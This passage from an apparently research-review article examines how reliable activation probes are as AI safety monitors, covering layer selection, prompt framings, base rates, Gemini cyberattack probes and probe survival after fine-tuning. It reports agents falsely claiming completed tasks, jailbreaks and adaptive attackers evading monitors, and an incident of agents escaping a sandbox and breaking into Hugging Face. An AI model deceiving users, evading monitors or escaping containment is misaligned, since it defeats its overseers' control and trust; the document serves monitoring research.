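Model size is a less consistent explanation. The sabotage probes improved on larger models, and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues got better results on a 70-billion-parameter model than Yoo and Skapars did on an 8-billion-parameter one. But of the models Haller and colleagues compared, the 70-billion-parameter Llama's separation of true from false statements degraded fastest as the wording became less familiar.

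Where the probe reads can matter as much as its training data. In the typo study, reading the whole message cut the loss from 12 points to less than one, and in Kumar's experiment AUROC was more than 0.4 higher at a different layer. A low score on changed inputs may therefore mean that the probe was badly placed, not that the activations lack the information.

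## How much of the score comes from the researcher's own choices?

On unseen styles of deception, Kumar's standard probe scored at chance at one layer and far above chance at another. Rerunning the code would reproduce either score, but the two scores suggest opposite conclusions. Besides the layer, researchers choose the prompts that define the property, the tokens to average over, the random seed and the software settings, and many papers report only one combination.

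If a researcher tries several options and reports the best score, that score will be too high on average. Fresh test data corrects for this, but it does not help when the researcher picks one option arbitrarily and another would have led to a different conclusion.

### The best of many layers

Suppose a researcher scores a meaningless direction on 42 positive and 42 negative examples. Its AUROC will vary around 0.5 by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.063. If the researcher may also reverse the direction, which turns an AUROC of 0.4 into 0.6, the AUROC at a single layer will exceed 0.624 about 5% of the time. With 20 independent layers, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Neighbouring layers give similar results, so a real model offers fewer independent tries than it has layers, but still more than one.

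In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) measured this effect on a family of Polish language models. The probes had to distinguish questions about 42 famous athletes from questions about 42 invented ones. Brzezinka shuffled the labels 1,000 times, each time retraining the probe on every layer and keeping the best score. These best scores averaged about 0.65, and their 95th percentile was between 0.72 and 0.74, depending on the model. A best-layer score of 0.70 would therefore have been weak evidence, even though it is well above 0.5. The probes trained on the real labels scored between 0.99 and 1.00, so the choice of layer does not explain their success.

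*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* turns the same procedure into a significance test. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) takes the best of 29 layers, A_obs, repeats the whole search B times with shuffled labels to get A₁ to A_B, and computes

p = (1 + number of shuffles with A_b ≥ A_obs) / (B + 1)

With 200 shuffles, none of which reaches the real score, p is 1/201, or about 0.005.

A researcher can avoid the bias by choosing the layer on other data. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* states in advance that it will use the earliest layer with the highest cross-validated AUROC on the training set, without consulting the evaluation sets. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) uses nested cross-validation, which repeats the choice inside each training portion and scores the chosen layer once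 on the held-out data. Over 50 repetitions, the procedure picked eight different layers, none more than 16 times. Reporting that count helps readers avoid attaching too much meaning to the exact layer.

Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, compared the two ways of choosing on networks trained on recordings of brain activity. They define the selection penalty as

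π = (best test score of any layer) − (test score of the layer chosen on validation data)

π averaged 0.034 over 36 combinations of model and task, and reached 0.191 in one. By definition, it can't be negative. It also combines two effects, because the best test score is partly luck and the validation data may have picked a worse layer. The figures are therefore a rough guide to the bias, and they may differ for language models.

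The choice of layer sometimes barely affects the score. In *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), one set of probes for underspecified questions scored between 0.885 and 0.934 at every layer of four models after the embedding layer, where the words enter the network. To measure transfer to new domains, the same paper chooses the best layer on test data and labels those scores as optimistic upper bounds. This is acceptable there because the paper argues that transfer is weak, and choosing the layer this way can only make transfer look stronger.

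### One method and 36 framings

To find a direction for "being tested", a researcher has to write some prompts stating that the model is being tested and others stating that it is in ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), for instance, uses 16 pairs of prompts matched for style, length and topic. The method does not specify the wording of the prompts. Noël, whose word-count check was described earlier, tested how much the wording matters.

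Noël wrote six framings that describe the task as an evaluation, such as a benchmark or a red-teaming exercise, and six that describe it as deployment. Pairing each evaluation framing with each deployment framing gave 36 pairs. Both framings in a pair wrapped the same task texts, so only the framing differed. For each pair and model, Noël used the difference of means between the two framings as the direction for scoring the 400 prompts from the word-count check. Noël reported the largest |AUROC − 0.5| at any layer, so 0.2 means an AUROC of 0.7 or 0.3.

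The primary experiment tested whether larger models score higher, using four sizes of Qwen2.5. The table shows three of the 36 pairs. All three use the same evaluation framing, in which the model is told that human supervisors are monitoring a trial. The last column is the correlation between the score and the log of the parameter count.

| Deployment framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation |
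|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent midway through a user's job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| Model behind a commercial application | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| Private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher would report that awareness of testing grows with size if they happened to write the first framing, but that it shrinks if they wrote the third. Across all 36 pairs, the correlation ranged from −0.988 to +0.939, with 21 positive and 15 negative values.

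A correlation over four points can easily be noise, so Noël split the 400 test prompts into random halves and calculated each pair's slope on both. The slopes from the two halves correlated at 0.776, or 0.874 after a standard correction for the smaller samples. The slope for a given framing is therefore not just noise from the choice of test prompts. Both halves use the same four models, though, so this does not show that other models of these sizes would produce the same slope.

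The directions also depended more on the framings than on the task texts. Across ten models from four families, two directions built from the same framings but different task texts were almost parallel, with a cosine similarity of 0.9995. Directions built from different framings had an average cosine similarity of 0.375, an angle of about 68 degrees.

### Why more test prompts do not help

If two examiners disagree about which of several students writes best, setting more essays and sending them all to one examiner will only establish that examiner's opinion more precisely. Generalizability theory, developed for measurement in psychology, estimates how much each choice contributes to the variation in results, for any design in which the result depends on several choices.

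Noël applied it to the probe scores. The model accounted for 0.8% of their total variance. Some of the rest is harmless for comparing models, because a framing that raises every model's score equally leaves their order unchanged. The generalizability coefficient leaves such variance out. It is the share of the variance relevant to comparing models that comes from stable differences between them:

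Eρ²(k, n) = σ²_m / (σ²_m + σ²_mw/k + σ²_mi/n + σ²_res/(kn))

Here k is the number of framings and n the number of blocks of test prompts. σ²_m is the variance between models. σ²_mw measures how much the differences between models change from one framing to another, σ²_mi does the same for blocks of test prompts, and σ²_res is the remaining variance. A coefficient of 1 would mean that another researcher with new framings and new test prompts would find the same differences between the models. A common standard is 0.80.

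With one framing, the usual practice, the coefficient was 0.018. More test prompts shrink the terms divided by n but don't change σ²_mw. If we set σ²_m to 1, Noël's results imply that σ²_mw is about 46, so even unlimited test prompts would raise the coefficient only to 1/(1 + 46), or 0.021. Unlimited framings would remove the 46 and raise the coefficient to 0.541. The remaining error would come from the test prompts, so a researcher would need more framings and more test prompts to reach 0.80.

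Noël recommends about nine framings, assuming that models differ as much as their published scores suggest. Those scores span 0.102 across the four models, but the models' averages over the 36 framings span only 0.023. The smallest model scored highest under 11 framings, and the largest model did under 14.

A low coefficient does not necessarily mean that the instrument is poor. If the four models hardly differ in how they represent being tested, even an excellent instrument would attribute little variance to them. Noël's repetition on two other families suggests that this matters:

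| Model family | Sizes | Range of correlations | Share positive | Variance due to model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 4 | −0.988 to +0.939 | 58% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3 | 6 | −0.622 to +0.999 | 67% | 3.2% |
| OLMo-2 | 4 | −0.843 to +0.995 | 83% | 13.1% |

The sign depended on the framing in every family, but on OLMo-2 five out of six framings gave the same sign, and the model's share was 16 times larger than on Qwen2.5. Noël acknowledges that the main figures come from four models in one family and that their size doesn't generalize to other families. The experiment also covers only one way of measuring whether models represent being tested, so it doesn't settle whether they do.

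### Were the framings unusually diverse?

Noël could have produced the wide range of results by writing framings that no other researcher would use. Noël replies that two published studies report correlations of opposite sign, and that both fall within the range. This reply is weak because the range covers nearly every possible correlation from −1 to +1, so almost any published value would have fallen inside it.

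The texts themselves are a better defence, since Noël prints the framings behind the table above and they read like ordinary system prompts. But the framings differ in meaning as well as wording. Some of the variation may come from measuring different things, because a private chat is a different situation from an automated job. Noël concedes that the 36 pairs are a designed set and that the size of the effect is specific to that design. A more direct test would run all the framings used in published studies on the same models.

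Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) provide independent evidence in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. They trained 2,000 deception probes on Gemma-2-9B, varying four choices. The pair of system prompts, one honest and one dishonest, explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the set of training facts and 0.6% for the choice of tokens. On Llama-3.3-70B, the prompts explained 71.0%. These percentages depend on how widely the researchers varied each choice. They tried only three layers, while the prompts ranged from white lies to forgery, so the result doesn't mean that layers are unimportant in general.

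The same study shows how picking the best prompt can inflate a result. The prompt pair that did best on separate validation data raised the mean AUROC over ten datasets from 0.689 to 0.721. Picking the best pair for each dataset after seeing its test scores raised the mean to 0.797, which Natarajan and colleagues call an upper bound found in hindsight. Some of that gain is probably real, because different prompts suit different kinds of deception, but the best of 23 pairs would look better than the baseline on most datasets even if all the pairs were equally good.

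### A direction with no content

Brzezinka shuffled the test labels, which shows how much a search over layers adds to the score but not how easy the test set is. Noël's content-free baseline keeps the true test labels and instead makes the direction meaningless, so it measures both effects together.

Noël used a released set of 204 pairs of prompts from one of the published studies. The original direction is the average difference between the two prompts in each pair. For the baseline, Noël flipped a coin for each pair to decide which prompt to subtract from which:

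d = (1/n) Σ sᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ), with each sᵢ equal to +1 or −1 at random

Noël then took the best layer as before and repeated the procedure with 200 sets of coin flips. Across four Qwen2.5 models and two ways of formatting the prompts, the average baseline was 70% to 116% of the published score. The published score for the 7-billion-parameter model was 0.190, below the baseline in both formats (0.220 and 0.203). For the smallest model, the published score of 0.211 was 2.07 standard deviations above the baseline in one format and 0.18 in the other. The released code does not record which format the study used.

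Arbitrary directions do so well partly because the two groups of test prompts differ in many ways, as the word-count check showed. In Noël's measurements, an arbitrary direction had an average AUROC of about 0.6 at a single layer, before any search for the best layer. A published score near the baseline therefore shows only that the test can't distinguish the proposed direction from an arbitrary one. The model may still have the concept.

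The coin-flip control works only if the difference within each pair varies from pair to pair. If every pair had the same difference, flipping signs would only shorten or reverse the direction, and the "content-free" direction would score the same as the real one. This could be a serious problem for Noël's own framings, where the direction from a single task text has a cosine of 0.9925 with the full direction. It is not a serious problem for the released set, where the cosine for a single pair is only 0.138.

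### Line breaks, rounding and random seeds

Two researchers who follow the same published description may still write different code. Noël built 12 versions of the pipeline, all consistent with the original method's description. They differed in details such as which layers to include, whether to drop tokens that contain only spaces, and how to encode line breaks. These differences accounted for 27.5% of the total variance, more than any other component. During the project, Windows-style line breaks remained after a file conversion, changed how the models split the text into tokens, and reversed the sign of a headline result.

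Changes in the arithmetic matter much less, at least while the text stays the same. Computers round after each step, so the order of additions can affect the result. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each 0.4 disappears in rounding, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. Graphics processors may add numbers in a different order depending on the batch size, which is the number of prompts they process together. An operator may also run the model at a different numerical precision than the researcher did.

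Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, varied both on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The experiment used batches of 4, 8 and 16 prompts, and three number formats: one with 32 bits and two with 16. Khatri trained 768 probes to classify film reviews by sentiment or detect spam messages, and tested each under the other settings. At the last token of the prompt, accuracy never moved by more than 0.47 percentage points. Khatri also counted how often the same probe gave the same example a different verdict in two runs:

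| Token read by the probe | Verdicts changed | Where the generated tokens matched | Where they differed | Mean change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last of the prompt | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% | 0.04 points |
| 5th generated | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% | 0.18 points |
| 10th generated | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% | 0.23 points |
| 20th generated | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% | 0.31 points |

Most of the probe's changed verdicts occur because the model generates different text. Rounding occasionally changes which word the model picks next, and from then on the probe reads a different answer. In the less precise 16-bit format, changing only the batch size caused a quarter of the examples to diverge by the twentieth token. In the 32-bit format, it changed none of 201,960 verdicts.

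Most of this doesn't show up in accuracy because the changes cancel out. At the twentieth token, 6,671 verdicts switched in one direction and 6,813 in the other. The AUROC moved by at most 0.05 percentage points. These results are reassuring for probes that read prompts, but they come from two fairly easy tasks and small batches. Safety monitors that work at low false positive rates may be more sensitive.

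Khatri trained each probe only once, and notes that a change of 0.47 points therefore can't be compared with the effect of a new random seed. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), which tests whether models can report on vectors that researchers inject into their activations, a probe's accuracy ranged from 80.8% to 85.6% over three seeds. In the brain-activity study by Jeon and colleagues, a new seed drew a new split of the data on some tasks, but changed only the network's starting weights and training run on others. On the latter tasks, probes on the pretrained networks gave the same result for every seed, but this does not show how much the score would vary with new data.

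### What to disclose

Readers can judge how far a score depends on such choices if the researcher reports:

- **Every framing tried, with its score.** An average would hide the disagreement between framings. If the study compares models, each framing needs a score for each model.
- **How the layer was chosen, and on which data.** If the choice used test data, the researcher should repeat the whole search with shuffled labels and report the result. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* also states that its main setting was chosen after seeing the results of a sweep, which tells readers to treat the figure as exploratory.
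- **The spread over seeds, and what each seed changed.** This should include new samples of the data where possible.
- **The score of a content-free direction under the same procedure.** The report should give its mean and standard deviation, and its cosine with the real direction.
- **The software settings.** These include the exact prompt format, the tokens left out, the pooling method, the numerical precision and the batch size.

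Preprocessing choices can change the result too. Brzezinka also tested a score that needs no training and measures how concentrated a layer's activity is after extreme values are clipped. On the smallest model, its AUROC at the best layer was 0.944 with the clipping level used in the paper and between 0.890 and 0.910 with three others. The signal was present at all four levels. Brzezinka reports all four results and says that the chosen level was the most favourable, so readers know to expect a somewhat lower AUROC.

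In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) report ten linear probes, including four built from different sets of contrasting prompts. They chose the layers using labels from the base model, then tested the probes on a version trained to mark its answer with a symbol when it recognises a test. None of the ten predicted the symbol reliably. If they had tried only one probe, readers could have blamed the failure on the wording of its prompts.

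Trying several framings usually takes little compute. Noël's main experiments, with 36 framing pairs on ten small models, took about six hours on one consumer graphics card.

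## What must be measured before a probe is used as a monitor?

A monitor's alarms lead to responses that cost money or annoy people, such as refusals, more expensive checks or staff reviews. The operator therefore needs to know how many of the alarms will be false. This depends partly on how rare harmful cases are, so it can't be calculated from the AUROC or the false positive and false negative rates alone.

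### How many alarms are correct?

Let π be the base rate, d the detection rate (one minus the false negative rate) and f the false positive rate. Of N requests, πN are harmful, and the monitor flags dπN of them. The other (1 − π)N are harmless, and it flags f(1 − π)N of those. The share of alarms that are correct is therefore

dπ / (dπ + f(1 − π))

Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and the monitor detects 95% of harmful requests and flags 1% of harmless ones. A million requests then include 100 harmful ones, of which the monitor detects 95. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so only 95 of its 10,094 alarms, or 0.94%, are correct.

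The same monitor looks much better on a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples:

| Base rate | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.94% |

At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, better detection barely increases the share of alarms that are correct. Catching all 100 harmful requests would raise that share only to 0.99%, while cutting the false positive rate to 0.01% would raise it to 49%. Confirming a rate that low takes about 30,000 harmless examples without a false alarm, because a monitor that raises no alarm on n harmless examples could still have a true false positive rate as high as about 3/n (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval).

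The base rate is also hard to measure. In the example, the monitor flags 1.0094% of all requests, and it would flag 1% if none were harmful. To infer the base rate from the number of alarms, an operator would have to know the false positive rate to within a few thousandths of a percentage point. The operator can estimate the share of alarms that are correct by reviewing a random sample of them by hand, but this gives no information about harmful requests the monitor missed.

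Whether a false-positive rate of 0.94% is acceptable depends on what the system does with flagged requests. If it refuses them all, it turns away about 1% of legitimate users' requests. If it sends them to a second, more careful check, that check must run on about 1% of traffic.

### An AUROC of 0.979 and 18.9% detection

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on the reports that AI agents write after a task. The agents worked in simulated email, shopping and payment apps, and each of the 477 tasks put them under pressure, such as a tool that failed or a notice that forbade part of the job. One agent used up its query quota, deleted no emails, and reported that it had deleted all the eligible ones. A language model compared each report with the log of the agent's actions and labelled the report deceptive if it materially misled the user.

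The best probe looked for falsification, meaning explicit claims that the log contradicts. On 332 runs by Gemini agents, it had an AUROC of 0.979:

| False positive rate, per turn | Falsifying runs detected |
|---|---|
| 1% | 7 of 37 (18.9%) |
| 2% | 21 of 37 (56.8%) |
| 5% | 37 of 37 (100%) |

Allowing one more false alarm per 100 turns tripled the number of detections. Many of the falsifying runs evidently scored above almost all the harmless turns but below the top 1% of them. Missing that top 1% barely affects the AUROC, as in the typo study. The figures are also imprecise because there were only 37 positive runs. The 95% confidence interval for the 56.8% figure is about 41% to 71%.

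The two rates in the table use different units. Zhang and colleagues count detections per run but false alarms per turn, and a run in the benchmark averages 16 turns. If false alarms occurred independently, a rate of 2% per turn would produce at least one false alarm in 28% of honest 16-turn runs (1 − 0.98¹⁶). In practice, false alarms probably cluster in some runs, which would lower the figure, but it could still be far above 2%. An operator who reviews whole runs needs the false alarm rate per run.

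The base rate of deception varied greatly between models. The judge labelled 24.8% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs deceptive, 2.2% of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's, and none of Claude Opus 5's. If the probe detected 56.8% of deceptive runs by every model and flagged 10% of honest ones, about 65% of its alarms would be correct for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 11% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and none for Claude Opus 5. The tasks were designed to tempt the agents, so the rates in ordinary use may be lower.

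Detection got worse when Zhang and colleagues combined the falsification probe with two others, for concealment and evasive wording, and raised an alarm if any of the three crossed its threshold. The combination had an AUROC of 0.943 and detected 35.9% of deceptive runs at a 2% false positive rate. Each added probe can produce more false alarms, so keeping the combined rate at 2% probably required higher thresholds.

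Zhang and colleagues probed the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash as it processed transcripts from the agents that wrote the reports, which were different models. This makes the method usable for models whose activations are not available, but the probes could detect only what was in the transcript. The natural comparison is therefore with a text classifier or a language model that reads the same transcript.

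### How Google tested its Gemini probes

Kramár and colleagues built probes that read activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to detect because they closely resemble legitimate questions from people who defend computer systems and are fairly similar to ordinary programming requests. Few published studies report as many of the figures that an operator needs.

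One study divided its prompts into nine categories and measured an error rate for each. No prompt appeared in more than one of the training, validation and test sets.

| Category | In training | In validation | In test | Weight of an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | Yes | Yes | Yes | 50 |
| Ordinary long prompts | No | No | Yes | 50 |
| Harmless security questions | Yes | No | Yes | 2 |
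| Harmless security conversations | Yes | No | Yes | 2 |
| Short attacks | Yes | Yes | Yes | 5 |
| Attacks over several turns | Yes | No | Yes | 5 |
| Long attacks | No | No | Yes | 5 |
| Known jailbreaks | No | No | Yes | 5 |
| Automatically generated jailbreaks | No | No | Yes | 5 |

Even the categories present in all three sets differ from set to set. The ordinary prompts in the training set came from one Google product, and those in the other two sets came from another. The ordinary prompts in the validation set were all unrelated to programming, while those in the test set were all about programming. Like leave-one-dataset-out testing, these differences prevent the probe from scoring well just by recognising a source. The long prompts average more than 900,000 tokens.

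To choose the threshold, Kramár and colleagues combined the error rates eᵢ, using the weights wᵢ in the table, and took the threshold that gave the lowest weighted error on the validation data:

weighted error = Σ wᵢeᵢ / Σ wᵢ

On the validation data, this weighting treats one extra percentage point of false alarms on ordinary prompts as equal to ten extra points of missed attacks. The weights apply to rates, and harmless requests vastly outnumber harmful ones, so one missed attack can still count for more than one false alarm. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, one percentage point of false alarms affects about 10,000 times as many requests as one percentage point of missed attacks, so the weights make one missed attack as bad as about 1,000 false alarms. If one request in 100 were an attack, the figure would be about ten. An operator with a different base rate, or a different view of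 how harmful each error is, should choose different weights.

Kramár and colleagues originally gave missed attacks a weight of 1, found that the probes then missed too many, and raised the weight to 5. They disclose the change and report the results for both weights, so readers can check how much the choice matters.

They also trained each kind of probe with 100 random seeds and kept the version with the lowest weighted error on the validation data. Compared with the median seed, this lowered the test error by 0.8 percentage points on average, although the median gain was only 0.3. Architecture mattered more, since with median seeds the test error was 6.4% for the linear probe and below 3% for the best architectures. For several architectures, the best seed on the test data did much better than the chosen one. This suggests that the validation data, which covered only two of the nine categories,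 was of limited use for choosing seeds.

### A test error of 3.53% with most long attacks missed

The next table gives some of the results. The last column is the weighted test error as Kramár and colleagues print it.

| Classifier | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Attacks over several turns missed | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
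| Linear probe, average over tokens | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 99.13% | 63.32% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 9.98% | 87.88% | 35.91% | 3.53% |
| Maximum probe, 20 heads | 1.12% | 82.14% | 9.51% | 0.0% | 20.85% | 38.14% |
| Rolling-window probe | 0.7% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 3.03% | 26.25% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.17% | 9.40% | 1.34% | 29.34% | 2.38% |
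| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.7% | 0.2% | 11.37% | 55.41% | 27.41% | 3.71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.58% | 6.06% | 13.51% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 0.2% | 16.01% | 13.42% | 20.85% | 2.21% |

The attention probe missed 9.98% of the short attacks and 87.88% of the long ones, yet its test error was only 3.53%. This is largely because the error is weighted to count false alarms on ordinary prompts most, and the probe raised almost none. The weighted error is useful for choosing between probes under one set of priorities, but it does not measure the share of attacks a probe misses.

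The precision of the figures also differs between categories. The test set has 33,132 ordinary short prompts but only 812 ordinary long ones. The attention probe flagged none of the 812, which is compatible with an actual false positive rate of up to about 0.37%.

### Why long prompts were hard, and what helped

An attention probe gives each token j a value vⱼ and a relevance aⱼ, and computes a weighted average:

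score = Σ exp(aⱼ)vⱼ / Σ exp(aⱼ)

A few relevant tokens can dominate this weighted average in a short prompt but barely affect it in a long one. Suppose ten tokens reveal an attack, and each has 1,000 times the weight of any other token. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, they make up 10,000/(10,000 + 990), or 91%, of the total weight. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, they make up 1.1%.

One remedy is to replace the average with a maximum. The probe has several "heads", each of which scores every token and keeps only its highest score, and the probe adds up these scores. But a longer prompt is more likely to contain a stray high score. If one harmless token in a million scored high enough to set off an alarm, a harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens would set one off 0.1% of the time, and a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens would do so 59% of the time. The maximum probe with 20 heads failed in this way,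 catching every long attack but also flagging 82.14% of the ordinary long prompts.

The rolling-window probe combines the two ideas by computing an attention-weighted average within every window of ten consecutive tokens and keeping the highest. The rest of the prompt therefore doesn't dilute evidence in one passage, however long it is, and a single stray token has less influence because it is averaged with its neighbours. This probe missed 3.03% of the long attacks, although its training data included no long prompts.

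Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve, a system that has a language model repeatedly rewrite a program and keeps the versions that score best. After about 2,500 attempts, it produced a more elaborate version of the maximum probe, with a test error of 2.53%. The search scored its candidates partly on long prompts, so this result is weaker evidence that a design can work on long prompts not used to develop it.

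Training an attention probe on long prompts also solved the problem, though it took 22 times the training resources. A better architecture made training on long prompts unnecessary here, but Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad generalisation needs both a suitable architecture and varied training data.

The rolling-window probe missed 26.25% of attacks that unfold over several turns, perhaps partly because the training set had only 41 examples. It also missed 42.46% of the automatically generated jailbreaks, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 20.65%. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the monitor.

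### Probes or language models?

Instead of training a probe, an operator can ask a language model whether a request is harmful. The last three rows of the results table show this approach, using Gemini models that read each request with a fixed instruction. Kramár and colleagues estimate that a probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run.

They write that one of their probes, a variant of the rolling-window design, outperforms all the language models. Their main results don't support this, since the variant's test error is 2.50%, higher than the 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.21% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The word they use elsewhere, "comparable", is more accurate, particularly as many of the confidence intervals overlap.

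The ranking also depends on the weights. With a weight of 1 for missed attacks, the rolling-window probe has a test error of 0.88%, lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.94%) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (1.32%). This is because the probe's threshold can be adjusted to suit the weights. Here it rises, so the probe flags fewer ordinary short prompts (0.21% instead of 0.7%) but misses more short attacks (16.71% instead of 8.58%). The language models return a yes or no, so their rates of each kind of error stay the same whatever the weights. Kramár and colleagues tried eight other instructions for the language models, but none reduced both kinds of error.

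### Passing uncertain cases to a language model

If 1 in 10,000 requests is an attack, about 1.3% of the rolling-window probe's alarms would be correct, based on its error rates on short prompts. A cascade can improve on this without running a language model on every request. The version Kramár and colleagues tested has two thresholds. Requests that score below the lower one pass, those above the upper one count as attacks, and a language model decides the rest.

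Combining the rolling-window probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower test error than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. The combination can do better than Flash alone because the probe is sometimes right where Flash is wrong. The evidence for this improvement is tentative, since the confidence intervals overlap and Kramár and colleagues picked the best setting from a curve drawn on test data. They also give two figures for the share of requests Flash handles at the lowest-error setting, 8% and about 3%, so the running cost is uncertain by a factor of more than two.

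The errors of the two stages are unlikely to be independent. Suppose, in a simpler cascade, that Gemini 2.5 Flash checks every alarm from the monitor in the first example. Flash flagged 0.3% of ordinary short prompts and missed 8.58% of short attacks. If it made errors at the same rates on the requests that the monitor flags, 74% of the final alarms would be correct. But a cybersecurity monitor's false alarms probably consist largely of harmless security questions, and Flash flagged 14.09% of those. At that false-positive rate, only about 6% of the final alarms would be correct. An operator therefore has to measure the second stage on the requests that the first stage flags.

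*AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* (2026), a research digest, summarises a production system from Anthropic that also uses a probe as a first stage. The probe screens all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a second stage. The system refuses 0.05% of production traffic, down from 0.38% for its predecessor. This rate includes correct refusals, so false alarms make up at most about 0.05% of traffic, or 500 per million requests. If 100 requests in a million were harmful, only one refusal in five would be correct even if the system caught them all.

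The operator of an AI agent also needs to know how quickly the monitor raises an alarm. OpenAI uses probes as the first of several layers, followed by language models that review the agent's reasoning and actions, agents that investigate whole transcripts, and human responders. According to BusinessToday's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the company tested the new system by replaying a recorded incident in which its agents escaped a restricted environment and later broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the break-in. OpenAI already knew about this incident when it ran the test, so a later case from September is better evidence. A model in training reached the internet through a misconfiguration, the system flagged it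 within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alarm three minutes later.

These times are for the whole system, not just the probes. They also need to be reported with a false positive rate, because a monitor that flagged every run would be even faster.

### Does the monitor survive an update to the model?

Companies often modify a model after they have built a monitor for it. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested how two common kinds of update, quantization and fine-tuning, affect probes that stay fixed. Quantization stores the model's numbers with fewer bits so that it takes fewer computing resources to run. Fine-tuning trains the model further, here with LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small addition to them. The operator can keep this addition separate or merge it into the weights. A third variant, QLoRA,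 fine-tunes a model that is already quantized.

Duan trained linear probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, each at six layers and with five subsamples of the training data. The probes were trained to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations or personal information, or to distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones that look unsafe. Duan then applied up to 12 updates to each model and scored the unchanged probes on the same test examples, which gave 2,520 comparisons.

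| Update | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | AUROC fell below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization (three families) | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA, kept separate | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| LoRA, merged | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.75% |

Quantization was mostly harmless to the probes, which fits Khatri's finding that changing numerical precision rarely altered how a probe classified a prompt. Fine-tuning often damaged the probes, whether or not the added weights were merged into the model.

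The percentages are less precise than you would expect from 2,520 comparisons, because those comparisons include only four distinct fine-tuning runs on each model, and the merged versions nearly duplicate the separate ones. The percentages also average over all six layers, whereas an operator would use the layer that works best. They are good evidence that fine-tuning can break a probe, but only a rough guide to how often it would break a given monitor.

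The damage also depended on what the probe was meant to detect. The next table covers all updates, including quantization:

| Target of the probe | Median change in AUROC | Median change in detection at a 1% false positive rate | AUROC fell by at least 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | −0.089 | −6.7 points | 57.1% |
| Harmful requests | −0.024 | −10.0 points | 35.9% |
| High-stakes situations | −0.014 | −11.7 points | 21.0% |
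| Unsafe or only apparently unsafe | −0.005 | −3.3 points | 7.9% |

The AUROC of the probe for high-stakes situations fell by only 0.014, but its detection rate at a 1% false positive rate fell by nearly 12 percentage points. An operator who checked only the AUROC after an update would have noticed little change. The personal-information probe had the largest fall in AUROC but a smaller fall in detection, perhaps because it detected fewer cases at that false positive rate before the update.

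When Duan trained new probes on a sample of the updated models, the probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance, so in most cases the models still contained the information.

That makes it possible to repair the old probe without labelling new examples, though the operator needs access to both versions of the model. The operator runs the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and uses the pairs of activations to fit a map A from the new activations to the old ones. The old probe then scores Ax instead of x. Duan tried this in 216 cases, 111 of which needed repair, and counts all 111 as successes. A repair counted if it recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or brought the AUROC back above 0.70. This standard is lenient, since a probe that had fallen from 0.95 to 0.65 would pass at 0.71. Typical results were much better. For example, the AUROC of the probe for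 harmful requests returned to between 0.954 and 0.958, compared with 0.951 before the update.

Duan recommends rechecking every monitor after fine-tuning and spot-checking monitors after quantization. An operator with many monitors can use a statistical model to decide which to check first. Duan trained one on facts available before the update, such as the kind of update and the probe's original accuracy. Rechecking the 30% of cases picked by this model found up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops in probe performance than rechecking 30% picked at random or from a table of past averages.

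The study tested only two small models, and every update kept the original architecture. When a company replaces a model with a newly trained one, there is no reason to expect the old probe's weights to fit the new activations, so the company needs a new probe and new measurements. Even for a repaired probe, both error rates must be measured again at the threshold in use, because Duan judged the repairs by AUROC, which does not measure error rates at a specific threshold.

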